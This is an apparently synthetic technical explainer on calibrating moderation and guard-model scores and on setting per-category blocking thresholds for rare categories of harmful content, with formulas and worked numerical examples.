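# Per-class recalibration and blocking thresholds for rare categories of harmful content

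## Scores, thresholds and calibration in moderation classifiers

A moderation classifier is a program that scores text or images for harmful content. Social platforms run these classifiers on users' posts, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. For each category of harmful content it covers, the classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1. The service's operator sets a threshold for each category and flags or blocks every item whose score reaches it.

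A self-harm score of 0.8 often does not mean there is an 80% chance that the text promotes or depicts self-harm. Recalibration aims to bring scores closer to the true probabilities. Engineers compare the classifier's scores with the correct labels on examples it did not see in training, then fit a correction to the raw scores. In machine learning, a "class" is any label a classifier can assign, and per-class recalibration fits a separate correction for each one. This is appealing in moderation because the categories differ so much, but some of the most serious categories are also the rarest, which leaves very few examples for fitting their corrections.

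### From prompt to decision

OpenAI runs a free moderation service whose current model covers 13 categories, including harassment, threatening harassment, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors. According to OpenAI's reference page *Moderations*, the service returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus an overall flag that is true when any category's flag is true.

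Suppose a user types "write something that will scare my ex into answering me". The classifier might return 0.82 for harassment, 0.46 for threatening harassment, 0.21 for violence and close to zero for everything else (the numbers are invented). An operator who tolerates rudeness but worries about threats could block harassment only from 0.90, block threatening harassment from 0.70, and send threatening harassment to a human reviewer from 0.40. The prompt would go to the reviewer because its threatening harassment score is above 0.40, even though its highest score, for harassment, is too low to block it.

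NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a documentation page for its guardrail software, shows developers how to refuse any message that OpenAI's model flags and, separately, any message with a violence score above 0.5. The threshold is a policy choice that the score alone cannot determine. The worked example in OpenAI's own guide is a frame from a war film with a violence score above 0.8. Even if the score is right, a film archive would want to keep the picture. The guide therefore tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and warns against using them as automatic blocking decisions.

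*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a three-outcome filter for prompts in Bangla. The filter refuses a prompt if its "unsafe" score is at least 0.43. Otherwise it calculates uncertainty as 1 minus the highest score of any label, and sends the prompt to review if the uncertainty is at least 0.45. It allows the rest. The developers chose both thresholds on 348 labelled prompts to balance missed harm against false alarms. They also keep a second setting, with a refusal threshold of 0.35, for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts.

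### One label or several

The Bangla filter is a multiclass classifier: it treats the labels as mutually exclusive, and its scores sum to 1. The usual way to obtain such scores is the softmax function, which turns a raw number $z_k$ for each of $K$ classes into

$$s_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

In a single-label classifier whose scores sum to 1, one class's score can rise only if another's falls. OpenAI's moderation service is multi-label and gives a separate yes-or-no judgement for each category, so its scores need not sum to 1.

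The difference between multi-label and multiclass classifiers matters because harmful text often falls into several categories at once. A threat of violence against a religious group is hate, a threat and violent content. A multi-label classifier can score all three at 0.95, but a multiclass classifier has to divide a total of 1 among its categories. It might give each of the three about 0.33, which leaves a clearly harmful message below a threshold of 0.5 in every category. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's report on its moderation models, describes a test set of 4,500 items in which human raters marked 141 as positive for more than one harm.

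### How a guard model yields a score

Many recent moderation classifiers are guard models, language models that screen the prompts or answers of another model. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A guard model's score comes from the logits of the few tokens that count as answers. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the general recipe, which is to keep only the answer tokens and renormalize. With "safe" and "unsafe" as the answers,

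$$p_{\text{unsafe}}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}=\sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If the logit of "unsafe" exceeds that of "safe" by 1, the score is 0.73. The score depends only on these two tokens. A model that puts 6% of its probability on "unsafe" and 2% on "safe" therefore gets the same score, 0.75, as a model that puts 72% and 24% there, although the first puts 92% of its probability on other tokens. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes an open guardrail platform, applies a configurable threshold to this score.

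Most guard models, as Liu and colleagues describe them, first produce the safe-or-unsafe verdict and only then name a category. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's first such model, has the verdict on one line and the codes of the violated categories on the next, with the score read from the first token. Used this way, the model has a single score for all harms together, and a rare category must share its threshold with the common ones. To get a score for one category, the operator includes only that category in the instructions and runs the model again. *ShieldGemma* builds this in. Its models receive the policy for one harm at a time and produce "Yes" or "No", and the score is

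$$\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+e^{LL(\text{No})/T}+2\alpha},$$

where $LL$ is the log-likelihood of the token, $T$ softens or sharpens the score and $\alpha$ pulls it towards 0.5. Google's published results use $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, settings at which neither device does anything.

Some systems return scores that are not probabilities. LLaDA-Guard, the subject of *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), outputs the difference between two log-likelihoods, which measure how well the text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe". The result can be any positive or negative number. Microsoft's Azure service, as *Llama Guard* described it in 2023, returned whole-number severity levels from 0 to 6. An operator can set a threshold on either kind of score, but has to convert the score to get a probability.

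### Counting the errors

Take 100,000 prompts, of which 100 belong to some rare category, and a threshold that produces these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that belongs to the category (100 in 100,000, or 0.1%). Recall is the share of harmful items that the threshold catches (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags (999 of 99,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (80 of 1,079, or 7.4%).

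So a filter that catches 80% of harmful prompts and flags only 1% of benign ones is still wrong in more than nine of ten flags, because the base rate of harmful prompts is so low. If 10,000 of the 100,000 prompts were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 8,000 correct flags and 900 false ones, a precision of 90%. Base rates differ widely between services and categories, and the test sets on which developers report results usually contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than live traffic.

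A threshold's operating point is the false-positive rate and recall it produces on given traffic. Raising the threshold lowers both or leaves them unchanged. Developers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when harmful items tend to score above benign ones. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These figures depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change them, but any threshold already in use would also have to be halved to keep the same operating point.

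### Calibration and how to measure it

Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies: of the items with a score of 0.8, 80% belong to the category. Writing $S$ for the score and $Y=1$ for "belongs to the category", the condition is

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s)=s\quad\text{for every } s.$$

OpenAI promised scores of this kind in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). It explained in a companion post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, that a threshold set on one model should therefore work much the same on its successor. In its current guide, OpenAI is more cautious, and warns that policies that use the scores may need recalibration as the model changes.

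Calibration is a property of groups of items, so nobody can check it on a single item. The standard way to show it is a reliability diagram, in which an analyst sorts items into bins by score and plots the share of positive items in each bin against the bin's average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The method comes from weather forecasting, and *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast was between 40% and 49%, so that bin is slightly above the diagonal.

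Expected calibration error (ECE), which *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) presents alongside a worst-bin version, condenses the diagram into a number. In its common multiclass form it looks only at the top prediction. For $N$ items in $M$ bins,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of items in bin $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ their average top score and $\text{acc}_m$ the share whose top prediction is right. Class-wise ECE measures the gap on each class's own score and averages over the classes:

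$$\text{ECE}_k=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{m,k}}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_{m,k}-\bar s_{m,k}\bigr|,\qquad \text{class-wise ECE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{ECE}_k,$$

with $\bar s_{m,k}$ the average score for class $k$ in the bin and $\bar y_{m,k}$ the share of the bin's items that belong to class $k$. Ten items and three classes are enough to show how the two can differ:

| Items | Benign score | Harassment score | Self-harm score | True labels |
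|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4 benign, 1 self-harm |
| 6–10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 benign, 3 harassment, 1 self-harm |

The top prediction for the first five items is "benign" with confidence 0.9. It is right for four of them, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1. For the other five, the top prediction is "harassment" with confidence 0.6, which matches its accuracy of three out of five. ECE averages these gaps over all ten items, which gives 0.05. When each class is measured separately, the benign and harassment scores also have an error of 0.05 each. The self-harm score has an error of 0.10, because it was 0.0 for the first five items and one of them was self-harm. Class-wise ECE is the average of the three errors, about 0.067. Self-harm is never the top prediction, so its score never enters ECE directly. A threshold of 0.5 on that score would miss both real cases.

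Class-wise ECE is the better of the two for moderation, but its weighting causes problems. It gives every class equal weight, and Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022) remark in a footnote to *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* that weights inverse to class frequency would seem more natural. A more serious problem is that it weights each bin by the number of prompts in it. In the table of 100,000 prompts, only 1,079 reached the threshold. If their scores averaged 0.57 while 7% of them were harmful, the scores would be off by 0.5 where blocking happens, but this would add only 0.005 to the category's calibration error because tens of thousands of benign prompts have scores near zero. A classifier that gave every prompt the base rate of 0.001 as its score would have no calibration error, but it couldn't distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones.

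For guard models with only two answers, the ECE that Liu and colleagues compute uses the model's confidence in the higher-scoring answer. A prompt with an unsafe score of 0.1 (90% confidence in "safe") therefore falls into the same bin as one with an unsafe score of 0.9, and the average combines errors in letting harm through with errors in blocking harmless text.

### The standard corrections

The usual recalibration methods convert a raw score $s$ into a corrected one without changing the classifier. The logit of a yes-or-no score is $\ell=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. For a guard model with two answer tokens, $\ell$ is the difference between their logits.

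| Method | Corrected score | What the data must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(\ell/T)$ | one number |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(a\ell+b)$ | two numbers |
| Beta calibration | $\sigma(a\ln s-b\ln(1-s)+c)$ | three numbers |
| Isotonic regression | best-fitting non-decreasing step function | position and height of every step |
| Histogram binning | share of positives in the item's bin | one share per bin |

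Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$, usually chosen to maximize the likelihood of the held-out labels. With $T=2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, which suits a classifier whose scores are too extreme in both directions. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever $T$ is, so no temperature can bring a score of 0.6 below 0.5, even if only 7% of the items with that score are harmful.

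Platt scaling, also known as logistic scaling, adds the missing shift. With $a=1$ and a shift of $b=-4$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.14, a reduction that a rare category may need. John Platt devised the method for support vector machines, whose raw outputs are distances with no upper or lower limit, and some software still applies the formula to $s$ directly instead of to its logit. Beta calibration lets the two ends of the scale stretch by different amounts, with $a$ acting mainly on scores near 0 and $b$ on scores near 1. Setting $a=b$ gives Platt scaling, and $a=b=1$ with $c=0$ leaves the scores unchanged.

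Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the held-out labels, merging neighbouring items wherever the labels fall as the scores rise. If four items in rising order of score are benign, harmful, benign and harmful, the middle two merge and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Silva Filho and colleagues point out a weakness of the method: the lowest and highest steps can imply complete certainty, as they do in this example on the basis of one item each. Histogram binning, an even cruder method, cuts the scale into fixed bins and replaces each score with the share of positives among the held-out items in its bin.

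Temperature scaling of a binary classifier's score always preserves the order of items. Platt scaling does so if the fitted $a$ is positive, and beta calibration does so if $a$ and $b$ are nonnegative and not both zero. Isotonic regression never reverses two items but often ties them. Histogram binning can reverse them. In a thirty-item teaching example by Silva Filho and colleagues, 43% of the items with scores of 0.3 to 0.4 are positive but only 29% of those with scores of 0.7 to 0.8, so binning would rank the second group below the first. Order matters to an operator because a correction that strictly preserves it changes only the threshold needed to block a given set of items, so it cannot separate harmful items from benign ones any better than the raw score did.

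With three or more competing classes, even temperature scaling guarantees only that the ranking of classes within each item is preserved, and it can change the ranking of items within a class. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) calls it the simplest method that enforces monotonicity, but this applies only to the ranking within an item. For example, suppose one item scores 0.50 on self-harm and 0.25 on each of two other classes, while a second scores 0.48 on self-harm and 0.52 on a single other class. At $T=2$, the first item's self-harm score drops to 0.41 and the second's rises to 0.49. Lowering the self-harm threshold would then catch the second item before the first, the reverse of the order before scaling.

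*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of these methods so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. For yes-or-no tasks, the best performers were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and a variant of Platt scaling with a squared term. Smooth corrections beat step-shaped ones. Binning often made predictions worse overall even as it improved ECE, which is a good reason not to rely on ECE alone. On older kinds of model for tabular data, no method consistently beat leaving the scores unchanged. The benchmark includes no language models, so its ranking is at best a reasonable prior for guard models.

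### Fitting the corrections class by class

An operator can fit any of these corrections once for the whole classifier or separately for each category. One-vs-rest recalibration is the more direct way to fit them separately. It treats each category as its own yes-or-no problem and fits that category's correction on all items. This suits multi-label moderation well, but in a multiclass setting the corrected scores no longer sum to 1 and have to be rescaled. Berta and colleagues note that fitting each correction independently can also distort the classes' probabilities relative to one another. Panchenko and colleagues' class-wise calibration instead fits one correction for each group of items that share the same top-scoring class. Its reported gains on imbalanced data are the main reason to expect the approach to help.

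But each separate correction needs its own examples. *Llama Guard* used a dataset with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about suicide and self-harm, and set aside a quarter of the data for evaluation, which would include about 22 self-harm prompts. Those few positives would have to be enough to estimate the two parameters of a Platt correction, or the ten proportions of a ten-bin histogram, and also to justify the threshold. Does fitting a correction for each class make thresholds for rare harms reliable, or does it mostly fit noise in a very small sample?

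## Theory: what a calibrated score gives a blocking threshold

If an operator has all the examples it needs and a category's corrected scores are perfectly calibrated, it can calculate the category's blocking threshold without more data. It only needs to know how harmful it would be to block acceptable content and how harmful it would be to let harmful content through.

### From costs to a threshold

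Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of blocking a benign prompt and $c_{FN}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a prompt is harmful with probability $p$, allowing it costs $p\,c_{FN}$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Blocking is at least as cheap when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP}\le p\,c_{FN}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ge t^*=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

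Elkan (2001) derived this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, in a slightly more general form where correct decisions can also carry losses. If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, and the operator should block a prompt even when it is 98% likely to be harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

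The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the operator doesn't have to express either in money. It does have to choose the ratio, and using one ratio per category is a simplification. In Elkan's card example, the cost of a miss grows with the size of the payment. Similarly, a category such as violence covers both vague boasts and detailed plans, which would have different thresholds if the operator could estimate the costs for each prompt separately.

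Human review adds a third option, which can be evaluated with the same comparison of expected costs. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 99, a review costs 0.2, and reviewers never err. Review has a lower expected cost than allowing when $99p > 0.2$, or at probabilities above about 0.002. It has a lower expected cost than blocking when $1-p > 0.2$, or at probabilities below 0.8. The operator would therefore allow prompts below 0.002, block those above 0.8 and review the rest.

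Some operators may prefer to maximize a summary measure such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rather than assign a numerical loss to a missed threat. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (Singh and Khim, 2022) proves that a threshold on the true probability of harm is still optimal for any measure that depends only on the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes, and that never gets worse when a classifier corrects a mistake. The best rule may have to decide at random for items exactly at the threshold.

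### Precision as an average score

Calibrated scores also give the operator the precision of its filter without any labels. Among prompts with a score of exactly $s$, a share $s$ is harmful. Averaging over all the prompts at or above the threshold gives

$$P(Y=1\mid S\ge t)=E\big[P(Y=1\mid S)\,\big|\,S\ge t\big]=E[S\mid S\ge t].$$

The left side is precision and the right side is the average score of the flagged prompts. If five flagged prompts have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected number of hits is their sum, 2.5, and the expected precision is 50%. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) proves that this average is an unbiased estimate of precision and converges on the true value as the sample grows. The paper also derives a margin of error by treating each flagged prompt as a coin toss weighted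 by its score. For the five prompts, the standard deviation is about one hit.

Precision is usually well above the threshold because it is an average over all blocked prompts, including those with high scores. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 gives a precision of 50%. The cost rule concerns only the least certain prompt the operator blocks, so a precision target and a cost ratio can lead to quite different thresholds on the same scores.

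All of this depends on calibration, and precision is especially sensitive to it. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested the average-score method on classifiers for three conditions in chest X-rays. The method estimated accuracy reasonably well, did considerably worse on recall and failed on precision, which they attribute to miscalibrated scores. When they varied the share of positive images from 5% to 95%, the method was accurate only where calibration error was low. In preliminary tests, temperature scaling, including a version with a separate temperature for each class, brought no conclusive improvement.

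### What a correction leaves unchanged

Now compare an operator that recalibrates with one that keeps the raw scores and tunes its threshold. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing correction. A raw score $S$ is at or above $t$ exactly when $g(S)$ is at or above $g(t)$:

$$\{S\ge t\}=\{g(S)\ge g(t)\}.$$

Blocking at $t$ on the raw scores therefore stops the same prompts as blocking at $g(t)$ on the corrected scores, with the same recall, false-positive rate and precision. This holds at every threshold, so recalibration does not change the curve of recall against false-positive rate. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves this for the tools that US courts use to predict violent re-offending, in response to people who hope recalibration will fix a tool's poor precision.

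Isotonic regression can give different raw scores the same corrected score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that every threshold on the corrected scores still has an equivalent on the raw scores. However, some raw thresholds can no longer be reproduced after correction. For example, if the correction merges all raw scores between 0.6 and 0.8 into one value, the operator can't set a threshold on the corrected scores that matches a raw threshold of 0.7.

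*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that recalibrating and then applying the cost rule's threshold $t^*$ gives the best decisions possible from the score alone. It also proves that if the true frequency of harm never falls as the raw score rises, the operator can make equally good decisions by leaving the scores alone and moving the threshold to the raw score at which that frequency reaches $t^*$. For example, if a Platt correction subtracts 4 from the logit, a threshold of 0.01 on the corrected score is the same as 0.36 on the raw score, and 0.5 is the same as 0.98.

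Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that recalibrating the scores and tuning a threshold on the raw scores both require an estimate of the calibrated probabilities. Tuning a raw threshold requires less, since the operator only has to find the point where the frequency crosses $t^*$. But the operator has to find a new point whenever its costs change, while a calibrated score works for any cost ratio. Elkan recommended tuning the raw threshold for naive Bayes, an old, simple classifier whose scores are too extreme but usually in the right order.

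A correction also cannot separate prompts that share a score. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) illustrates this with a language model whose confidence is 0.9 when only 80% of its answers are right, which gives an average squared error of 0.17. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 makes it calibrated and reduces the error to 0.16, the lowest that any correction of that score can achieve. The remaining error comes from giving the same confidence to answers that are always right and answers that are always wrong. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this kind of error "grouping loss". A moderation classifier that gives 0.9 both to threats and to news reports quoting threats has the same problem, and the operator needs a better classifier or additional information to solve it.

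Their experiments on hate speech show how these two sources of error affect decisions. Miscalibration has a cost only where it changes a decision. If a raw score $s$ is on one side of $t^*$ and the true frequency of harm at that score, $c(s)$, is on the other, the expected loss is

$$(c_{FP}+c_{FN})\,\lvert c(s)-t^*\rvert,$$

and otherwise it is zero. With costs of 1 and 99, a prompt with a score of 0.9 and a true probability of 0.4 costs nothing extra, because the operator blocks it either way. A prompt with a score of 0.005 and a true probability of 0.03 costs 100 × 0.02 = 2, as much as two false alarms, although its calibration gap is only a twentieth as large.

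Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets at 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. An estimate built from the formula closely tracked how much isotonic recalibration improved decisions ($r^2$ = 0.88). ECE and three other measures of calibration error were almost unrelated to the improvement. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression, but fine-tuning a model's last layer did better. A fall in ECE on moderation data is therefore weak evidence that blocking decisions have improved, at least for a yes-or-no task like this one.

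### When a separate correction changes decisions

Recalibrating a single category is equivalent to moving its threshold if the operator is free to move it, but many operators are not. If a policy fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every category, subtracting 4 from the logits of the threat score has the same effect as raising the raw threshold for threats to 0.98, which lowers both false alarms and recall. This can be the wrong change for a rare and serious category. Calibration tends to lower such a category's scores when the classifier was developed on data with many more harmful examples, so an operator that recalibrates and keeps a threshold of 0.5 may block almost nothing. Recalibration is useful only with a threshold on the same probability scale, such as the 0.01 from the cost rule.

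The need to compare categories is a stronger reason to recalibrate each one separately. Suppose one prompt has a raw threat score of 0.7 and a calibrated score of 0.02, while another has a raw harassment score of 0.6 and a calibrated score of 0.5. If the loss is 99 for a missed threat and 5 for missed harassment, the expected losses from allowing the prompts are 1.98 and 2.5. A reviewer with time for only one should take the harassment case, even though its raw score is lower. Separate thresholds on the raw scores can determine which prompts join the review queue, but not their order.

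Calibrated scores also let an operator add up risks across categories. Suppose a prompt has a probability of 0.008 in each of three categories, all with a miss cost of 99. Each probability is below the blocking threshold of 0.01. But if the costs of the three harms add up, allowing the prompt costs 3 × 0.008 × 99 ≈ 2.4 on average, while blocking it costs at most 1.

In a multiclass classifier, separate corrections can even change the order of prompts within one category, because the classifier has to rescale the corrected scores to sum to 1. Sood, in *Rank-Preserving Calibration for Multiclass Classification*, gives an example with three classes in which the correction multiplies the second class's score by 100:

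| | Original scores | First class's score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.51, 0.48, 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Item 2 | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0.16 |

Item 1 was ahead on the first class and is now far behind, because it had a large score on the class that the correction boosted. Rescaling can therefore change the first class's recall and false-positive rate at every threshold, for better or worse, even though the correction itself left that class's score unchanged. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) attributes the weakness of one-vs-rest recalibration to its assumption that a class's probability depends only on that class's score. Methods that fit the corrections first and rescale afterwards don't account for the effect of rescaling. This problem doesn't arise in a multi-label classifier.

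The class-wise calibration of Panchenko and colleagues can reorder prompts for a different reason. It chooses the correction by a prompt's top-scoring class, so if two prompts have a self-harm score of 0.3, one might move to 0.05 because its top class is "benign" and the other to 0.4 because its top class is "harassment". The top class adds information to the self-harm score, so the method could in principle rank self-harm prompts better than the raw score does. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also propose correcting scores by group, but they base the groups on the classifier's internal representation of the text. They prove that this correction beats plain recalibration when the operator knows the true frequency in every group. They also warn that groups with too few samples give bad estimates, and the groups that matter for a rare category are likely to be small.

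### Moving a score to a different base rate

Scores that are calibrated on a test set stop being calibrated when the base rate changes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction. If class $k$ had base rate $\pi_k$ in the old data and has $\pi'_k$ in the new, its score $p_k$ becomes

$$p'_k=\frac{(\pi'_k/\pi_k)\,p_k}{\sum_j(\pi'_j/\pi_j)\,p_j}.$$

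For a yes-or-no score this is simpler in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a prompt is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text. If the base rate changes but the strength of the evidence does not, only the base-rate odds need replacing.

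Take a category with a base rate of 0.017%, or 17 prompts in 100,000, a figure whose source appears under "Deployed moderation systems and their per-category thresholds". Suppose the developers calibrated its score on a test set that was half harmful, and a live prompt scores 0.9. On the test set the base-rate odds were 1 and the prompt's odds were 9. On live traffic,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=9\times\frac{0.00017}{0.99983}\approx0.00153,\qquad p'\approx0.0015.$$

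The chance that the prompt is harmful is about 0.15%, or one in 650. That is well below even the 0.01 threshold that applies when missing a harmful prompt is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A prompt would need a test-set score of 0.983 for its corrected probability to reach 0.01, and 0.9998 for it to reach 0.5. The correction subtracts 8.68 from every score on the logit scale. Like any Platt shift, it leaves the ranking unchanged.

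The same base rate limits precision. Applied to one million prompts, a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch 153 of the 170 harmful prompts and flag about 1,000 of the 999,830 benign ones. Its precision would be 153 out of 1,153, or about 13%.

Pollanen expresses the limit through the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate. For a precision of at least $\alpha$ at base rate $\pi$, a filter needs

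$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}\ge\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

At a base rate of 1%, a precision of 50% requires a ratio of 99. At 0.017% it requires about 5,900, and the example filter's ratio is only 900. To reach 50% precision with recall still at 90%, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.015%.

Real classifiers can fall far short of this. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a fine-tuned safety classifier with 40% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, a ratio of 40. With the same rates on the rare category, it would produce 68 hits and about 10,000 false alarms per million prompts, for a precision of 0.7%. When the classifier reasoned before answering, recall at the same false-positive rate fell to 13.8%, although reasoning generally improved accuracy in the study.

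A low base rate can also determine which of two detectors is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a combination of several detectors of AI-generated images with a single detector. At a base rate of 1%, the combination has a precision of 13% and the single detector 57%, because the combination's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

A precision of 13% isn't necessarily too low. If a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of 99, the 17 misses and 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example total 2,683, compared with 16,830 for blocking nothing. But precision is an average over all flagged prompts, so the threshold can still be badly placed. Suppose only one of the 500 lowest-scoring flagged prompts is harmful. Letting all 500 through would avoid 499 false alarms and add one miss, reducing the total by 400.

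The odds formula makes the strong assumption, stated by Saerens and colleagues, that harmful items look the same in both datasets, as do benign ones, and only their proportions change. This is plausible if the developers drew harmful and benign examples at random from live traffic and changed only the mix, but doubtful if they collected harmful prompts from people paid to attack the model or chose benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. If the assumption fails, the formula corrects only for the change in proportions, and the adjusted scores may not be calibrated on live traffic.

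When the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. Their procedure starts from the old base rate, corrects all the scores, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. On an artificial dataset, with a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes, it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% when the true share of one class was 10%. But it estimated that share at 14.7%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high, and an error a hundredth as large would still be nearly three times the base rate of 0.017%.

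*Just Ask Jev* (2026), a paper on detecting alignment failures in AI systems, offers a less favourable result.

 

In *Just Ask Jev*, the procedure lowered the median F1 across 31 benchmarks from 0.706 to 0.690 or 0.571, depending on the base rate it started from. Choosing a threshold using ten labelled items raised the median to 0.793. This method doesn't work for a very rare category, because ten random prompts would almost never include a harmful one.

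### Calibration error for a rare category

A base rate this low also makes class-wise ECE a poor guide. Consider a classifier that always outputs zero for the category. All its scores fall into one bin, where the average score is 0 and the share of harmful prompts is 0.00017. The category's calibration error is therefore 0.00017, which looks excellent even though the classifier never catches a harmful prompt. In an average over 13 categories, this error would add about 0.000013 to the total.

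The filter with 90% recall can look worse than this. Suppose it gives all 1,153 flagged prompts a score of 0.9 and every other prompt a score of 0.000017, which is the true frequency among them. The table compares it with two constant classifiers and with a recalibrated version of itself. Squared error is the average squared difference between score and label. Log loss is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label.

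| Classifier | Harmful prompts blocked at 0.01 | Category's calibration error | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 of 170 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 | infinite |
| Always 0.00017 | 0 of 170 | 0 | 0.00017 | 0.0016 |
| Filter, flagged prompts at 0.9 | 153 of 170 | 0.00088 | 0.00083 | 0.0025 |
| Filter, flagged prompts at 0.133 | 153 of 170 | 0 | 0.00015 | 0.0007 |

The uncorrected filter catches 153 harmful prompts and has five times the calibration error of a classifier that always outputs zero. Recalibration removes this error without changing any decisions at a threshold of 0.01, but at a threshold of 0.5 the recalibrated filter would block nothing.

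*TCE* (2023) describes the same effect on real imbalanced datasets. When nearly all predictions fall into one bin, ECE amounts to comparing the average score with the overall share of positives, and several models can have a small ECE despite large deviations elsewhere on the scale. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) points out that on balanced data, a high enough temperature makes class-wise ECE perfect by flattening all scores to one divided by the number of classes. The paper recommends reporting log loss or squared error alongside class-wise ECE. For the rare category in the table, the recalibrated filter and the constant classifiers have nearly the same squared error. Log loss separates them better, but it still ranks a constant score above the uncorrected filter. Only recall and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold show directly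 what the filter does.

Class-wise ECE and log loss also give different rankings in practice. Arad and Rosset ranked eight options, including no correction, on seven text and image datasets. One-vs-rest isotonic regression had a better average rank than the uncorrected scores on class-wise ECE for all seven datasets, but ranked below them on log loss for five. Its log loss is probably worse because isotonic regression often sets the lowest scores to exactly zero, which produces a very large loss when such an item turns out to be positive.

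A tiny calibration error can badly distort an operator's estimate of recall. The expected number of missed harmful prompts is the sum of the scores below the threshold. In the example, 998,847 prompts are below it and 17 of them are harmful. If their average score were 0.0001 instead of 0.000017, the category's calibration error would rise by less than 0.0001. But the operator would estimate 100 misses instead of 17, and a recall of 60% instead of the true 90%.

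## Theory: how many labelled examples a rare category needs

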